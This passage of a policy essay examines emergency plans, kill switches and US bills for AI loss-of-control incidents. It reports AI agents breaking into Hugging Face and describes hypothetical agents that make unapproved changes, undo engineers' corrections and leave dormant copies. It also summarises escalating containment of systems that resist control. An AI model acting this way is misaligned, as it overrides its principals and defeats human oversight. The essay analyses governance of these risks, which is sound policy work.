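The government faced a small version of this problem in the autumn. After Cloudflare's chief executive warned that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic, three federal cyber offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption sooner. Their assurance may be accurate, but hardly anyone outside the field can check it. Although a company can search its own records for traces of ARTEX, its customers cannot test whether somebody has learned to read their messages.

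Outages make it even harder for officials to be believed. In the weeks before the FBI's December warning, failures hit Microsoft's services, the Agriculture Department and the National Security Agency. Officials blamed most of them on technical faults, though the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. In a loss of control, officials might not know for days whether an attack, a faulty repair or the model itself had caused a failure, and the company that built the model might be the only one able to tell them. Even the company might need days to find out, as OpenAI did in July.

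## Emergency plans and powers being written for AI

Agencies could warn people openly about the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 partly because they already had alerts and reporting rules for hacking. Governments and research institutes are now planning for AI emergencies that would not fit those routines. Most of the plans would give officials power over AI models and the companies that build them. Few assume the public will riot or flee, so the plans show little sign of classic elite panic.

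The emergency plans and powers being written for AI are much weaker on public information. Bills in the US Congress deal with who could suspend a model and on what grounds, but the published summaries include little about what officials should tell people in the meantime. Officials who feared the public's reaction could still withhold information.

### Plans from China, RAND and Chatham House

China's government has already added AI to its national emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In English, that phrase could mean monitoring by the public or of the public.

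A Chinese national standards committee set out the working details in September 2025, in guidelines for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which could reveal somebody planning an attack on a power grid, but also who is criticising the government's response.

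An older rule shows more clearly how Chinese officials see the public. Since 2023, companies have had to register a model and pass a security assessment if it has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities". The government treats a model's ability to stir people up as a danger in itself. The rule is closer to fear of the public than anything in the American bills, but a settled policy of political control explains it better than panic does, because Chinese controls on public discussion are much older than these models.

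*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warns that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. In June 2026, without clear thresholds, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

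Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on how to detect it. They also recommend emergency exercises for developers, tracking of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. None of their main recommendations is about warning the public.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British institute Chatham House, treats a crisis partly as an opportunity. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI almost impossible for now, but that a crisis might change that, as the 2008 financial crash led to new rules for banks. It therefore calls for governments to draft treaties in advance.

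The plan for emergency powers is fairly careful. Governments would define the triggers beforehand, and the powers would take effect automatically when an event met them. Officials could then demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency rules. Fixed triggers would make it harder for a frightened minister to invent an emergency, but a badly chosen trigger could activate the powers when they weren't needed.

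Wilkinson and colleagues also hope that rules made in a crisis will last, which amounts to a deliberate ratchet. They admit that crises often produce bad rules, which is why they want to prepare drafts early. But they list weakened "vetoes" among the things that make agreement possible in a crisis, and some of the people who lose their veto may have good objections.

### Emergency orders in Congress

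By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier models, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model, even when there is no emergency. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model. Its sponsors promise a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Rep. Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

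The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office sets out the emergency powers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which she has since revised. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does property damage of over $1 billion. The incident would have to involve help with weapons, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

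The Secretary could act on a preliminary judgement for 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. Each order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace* called FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached".

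The 45-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, because the restrictions lasted only 18 days. The duty to give reasons would have mattered more, since the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. FRONTIER would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but they could still try other grounds, such as controls on exports to foreigners.

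The table compares the plans and bills.

| Plan | Who acts | Trigger | Main powers | Limits and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidelines | AI companies, within the national emergency system | Four levels of severity | Real-time monitoring of models | Companies assess their own response |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Governments and developers | None agreed yet | Containment, incident reports, tracking of computing power | Protection for whistleblowers |
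| Chatham House (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Governments | Defined in advance | Demands for data, temporary restrictions | Judicial limits and transparency |
| FRONTIER, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspending development, release or internal use | 45 or 90 days; courts; reports to Congress |
| SAFE AI | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Halting a model | Sponsors promise due process |
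| MONITOR | Commerce Department regulator | None needed | Refusing approval for release | Independent organisations assess models |

The officials who hold these powers will need people who can judge the evidence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July version, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would carry it out. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If those include the evaluators inside companies, the Secretary would depend on companies or intelligence agencies for information until then.

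The Trump administration already controls the release of some models without any of these laws. Executive Order 14409 set up an officially voluntary review before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" in "near-total secrecy". Five Democratic senators also complained about opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. These critics are political opponents of the president, but the unexplained shutdown in June supports their complaint. MONITOR would give the government similar control over releases, but under a law that Congress had debated in public.

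The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further than emergency powers. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI superior to humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The main objection, stated in Reason's headline, is that the list covers models people already use. In December, Newsweek ran the headline *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, but a senator cannot declare a national emergency, so his speech had no legal effect.

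### Kill switches

On 21 September Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said the state could next consider "AI kill switches" (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*). She was introducing a new official whom she called the "sheriff of AI street". The state still had little capacity, with its new AI oversight office getting its first full-time hire only three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Edwards (2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*) writes that Hochul was following California's lead while Congress failed to act.

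Hochul had suggested a shutdown power but had not worked out its details. In November she promised to make AI regulation a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). New York would have to decide who could order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how to enforce the order on computers in other states.

The idea has support from both parties in Washington. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Representative Ted Lieu's bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security.

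Two news reports describe the trigger for a shutdown under Lieu's bill differently. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes shutdowns in "certain emergency situations", while Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes orders against systems that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm". If that capability alone were enough, the department could shut down a model that had caused no harm.

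A kill switch would have done little to stop the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. A kill switch also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend kill switches but also describe a narrower tool, a "circuit breaker" that stops a model when it starts to produce particular dangerous outputs. It could block help with a biological weapon while leaving the model running for a hospital or a bank.

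### When an emergency would end

An escaped AI system might give no clear sign that it was gone, unlike a flood, which visibly recedes, or an epidemic, which shows up in case counts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents and increasingly severe measures against systems that deliberately resist control. Officials would first monitor a resisting system more closely and isolate particular machines. If that failed, they would shut down parts of networks and cut off the system's computing power. In the worst case, they would shut down electricity supplies and accept catastrophic harm to prevent human extinction or something close to it.

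Very high stakes can justify drastic action on weak evidence. Suppose a blackout would kill 100,000 people but would certainly stop a system that would otherwise kill 10 million. Ordering the blackout saves lives on average if the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real. But if officials acted whenever the chance was just above 1%, about 99 in 100 blackouts would kill people when there was no real threat. Better detection could avoid most of those deaths, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to other researchers.

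Gruetzemacher also advises officials not to relax containment until they have eliminated the threat, because a system might have left dormant copies on other devices. That is sensible if such copies exist, but no search can prove that every copy has gone. The law would have to set an end date so that a government couldn't use this uncertainty as an excuse to keep its powers indefinitely.

FRONTIER's July version partly does this. An order would lapse after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the risk had passed. But the summary mentions no limit on renewals, and Congress would receive reports without having to vote. Ackerman's scheme would require a larger majority in Congress for each successive extension. The right to a hearing belongs to the developer, so a hospital that relied on a suspended model might have no way to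 object if the developer chose not to contest the order.

The bill also restricts the government less than it restricts companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If officials used a frontier model to watch protesters or attack a foreign network, and a court considered this lawful, the emergency rules would not restrain them.

### What the public would hear

Wilkinson and colleagues want leaders to frame a crisis in a way that builds public understanding and political support "while avoiding panic, misinformation and misattribution". They offer no evidence that panic is likely. The aim of winning support matters more than the mention of panic, because a message written to win support may leave out facts that would help people protect themselves. But Wilkinson and colleagues also call for independent, verified sources of information, which would make it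 harder to mislead the public.

One of their own cases shows that reassurance can be honest. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers in British hospitals, and ambulances had to go elsewhere. Political leaders correctly said that the attack was global and had not targeted Britain. By the evening a security researcher had stopped the ransomware spreading by registering a web address. Neither the public nor the authorities knew much about the source of the attack that day.

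The sponsors of the American bills do not write as if they feared the public. When Jacobs released the SAFE AI outline, she said that Americans were "rightly concerned" about AI. Politicians have an obvious reason to agree with worried voters, but she still treated their worry as reasonable. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) warns about "rogue collusive AI agents" and companies that regulate themselves.

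Secrecy could come from other sources. In October the White House put its new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An intelligence chief may see threats early, but intelligence agencies are used to releasing very little. The summary of the FRONTIER Act provides for sending emergency orders to Congress but mentions no duty to publish them. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. After the silence about OpenAI's German wiki, that is a serious gap, because employees may be the only people who know something has gone wrong.

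### A hypothetical: three days without payments

In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026) notes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance all year. The following invented case shows how officials' expectations could change the outcome.

Card payments and bank transfers stop across the United States on a Tuesday morning and don't return until Friday morning. A large payments company had been using AI agents to repair its software, and the agents have made unapproved changes and keep undoing the engineers' corrections. On the first day, nobody can tell whether the cause is an attack, a faulty repair or a loss of control. Cash machines still work but will soon run low.

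Suppose officials expect unrest. They tell the public that the failure is routine maintenance, and privately brief the largest banks. Shoppers can see that every card is failing, so few believe this explanation. By evening a rumour spreads that accounts have been wiped, and people queue for cash. On Wednesday police guard banks and supermarkets, which makes the rumour more convincing. Investigators collect angry posts and ask AI companies for customers' conversations about the failure. The government then orders, without explaining why, that the model behind the agents be switched off everywhere, so small banks lose the tool they were using to check their own systems.

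By Thursday the queues are longer and some shelves are empty, so officials conclude that they were right to expect trouble. Payments return on Friday, but the monitoring continues because nobody can show that every copy of the agents is gone. Officials have made most of these mistakes in past crises, though seldom all together, so a real government would probably make only some of them.

Now suppose officials choose early disclosure, limited powers and review. By midday on Tuesday they publish a list of which payments have failed and which still work. They say they do not know the cause but that AI agents may be involved, and they announce when they will next report. Banks waive late fees and let every customer withdraw the same modest amount of cash. Delivery vans take extra cash to districts where many people have no credit or savings.

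The government switches off only the agents working on payments, under a published order that gives reasons and expires after a week. Small banks keep the model for their own repairs. Officials do not publish how they plan to contain the agents, because attackers could use the details and the agents might read them. Investigators ask for the payments company's logs but not customers' conversations. Afterwards an independent inquiry examines the logs and the records of officials' meetings.

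The open response could also go badly. News of the failure would send some people to cash machines, and a limit on withdrawals could send more. Officials might say savings were safe and then find some records were corrupt, so they should promise only what they have checked. But people would notice the failure either way, and secrecy would leave them less time to prepare.

One precedent is from March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every American bank during a wave of bank runs and explained on the radio how they would reopen. Depositors then brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. His explanation was only part of the reason, because a new law had also given banks access to more currency.

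The American proposals might not help much in this case. The July text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, counts deaths, serious injuries and damage to or loss of property. Three days of missed sales might not qualify, so the Secretary might lack the power to act even though most people would call it an emergency. Reporting deadlines are also too slow to give the public a warning on Tuesday. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Europe's code of practice, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, allows two days for "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", and lawyers could argue over whether a three-day failure was irreversible.

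### The charge that AI safety is itself elite panic

Some critics see the fear behind these plans as the real panic. In *Frontier Panic*, published in Palladium, the geographer Wakefield (2026) argues that AI has replaced climate change as the catastrophe that justifies new authority. Wakefield points out that "frontier model" once meant a cutting-edge system, but around 2023 companies and governments began using it for something dangerous that needed special oversight. In Wakefield's view, an authority that announces a catastrophe makes itself necessary by promising to hold it back. Wakefield argues that people who want to experiment with AI then lose their freedom, and that a surveillance state may arrive "in the name of safety".

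The argument about incentives has some merit. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos probably helped the company in Washington, and emergency powers make a regulator more important. But people who gain from a warning can still be right. Wakefield opens with the Hugging Face breach and accepts that AI poses some real risks, yet treats models going rogue mainly as a story Anthropic tells. The essay gives no way to tell a justified warning from an exaggerated one. The comparison with climate change has the same problem, because scientists have measured the warming, even if some activists' predictions are wrong.

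A more careful article in New Humanist (Winter 2025) warns that some AI safety experts could act as "moral regulators", who use the law to impose their private fears on everyone. It argues that people who think extinction is at stake may stop weighing costs and benefits, and may dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. It adds that laws remain after panics fade. Some researchers share part of this concern. Somani and colleagues also want governments to track the computing power behind advanced models, and a 2024 report on such monitoring warned that it could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

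The New Humanist article does not oppose regulation, however. It also warns that corporate lobbying could weaken the rules, citing the 2024 defeat of a California safety bill. It praises the EU's AI Act for its clear rules and focus on high-risk uses, but criticises it for having reviews but no firm expiry dates. It objects to how governments might act on a fear that could turn out to be right.

"Elite panic" is probably also the wrong name. Most of these experts fear the technology rather than the public, so the label fits only if they are overreacting. Many ordinary people share the worry. In a 2024 YouGov poll cited by New Humanist, 39% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. The experts also include people with a financial interest in building AI. Chief executives and chief scientists were among those who signed the July statement on pacing development, according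 to Rep. Whitesides's office. Some of them may hope that rules will slow their competitors, but a slowdown would also restrict their own work.

The best reply to the charge is that some of the hazards have already occurred, in the Hugging Face breach and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026. These events justify incident reports, independent testing and a limited power to stop a dangerous model. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the case for a ban depends on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist. In a 2023 survey that New Humanist cites, the median expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, once built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. That risk is high enough to take seriously, but such estimates are guesses.

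Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told New Humanist that governments had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI. If he is right, a law that takes 18 months to take effect could arrive too late. An emergency power that expires would partly solve this problem, and a mistaken order under it would do less lasting harm than a mistaken permanent ban.
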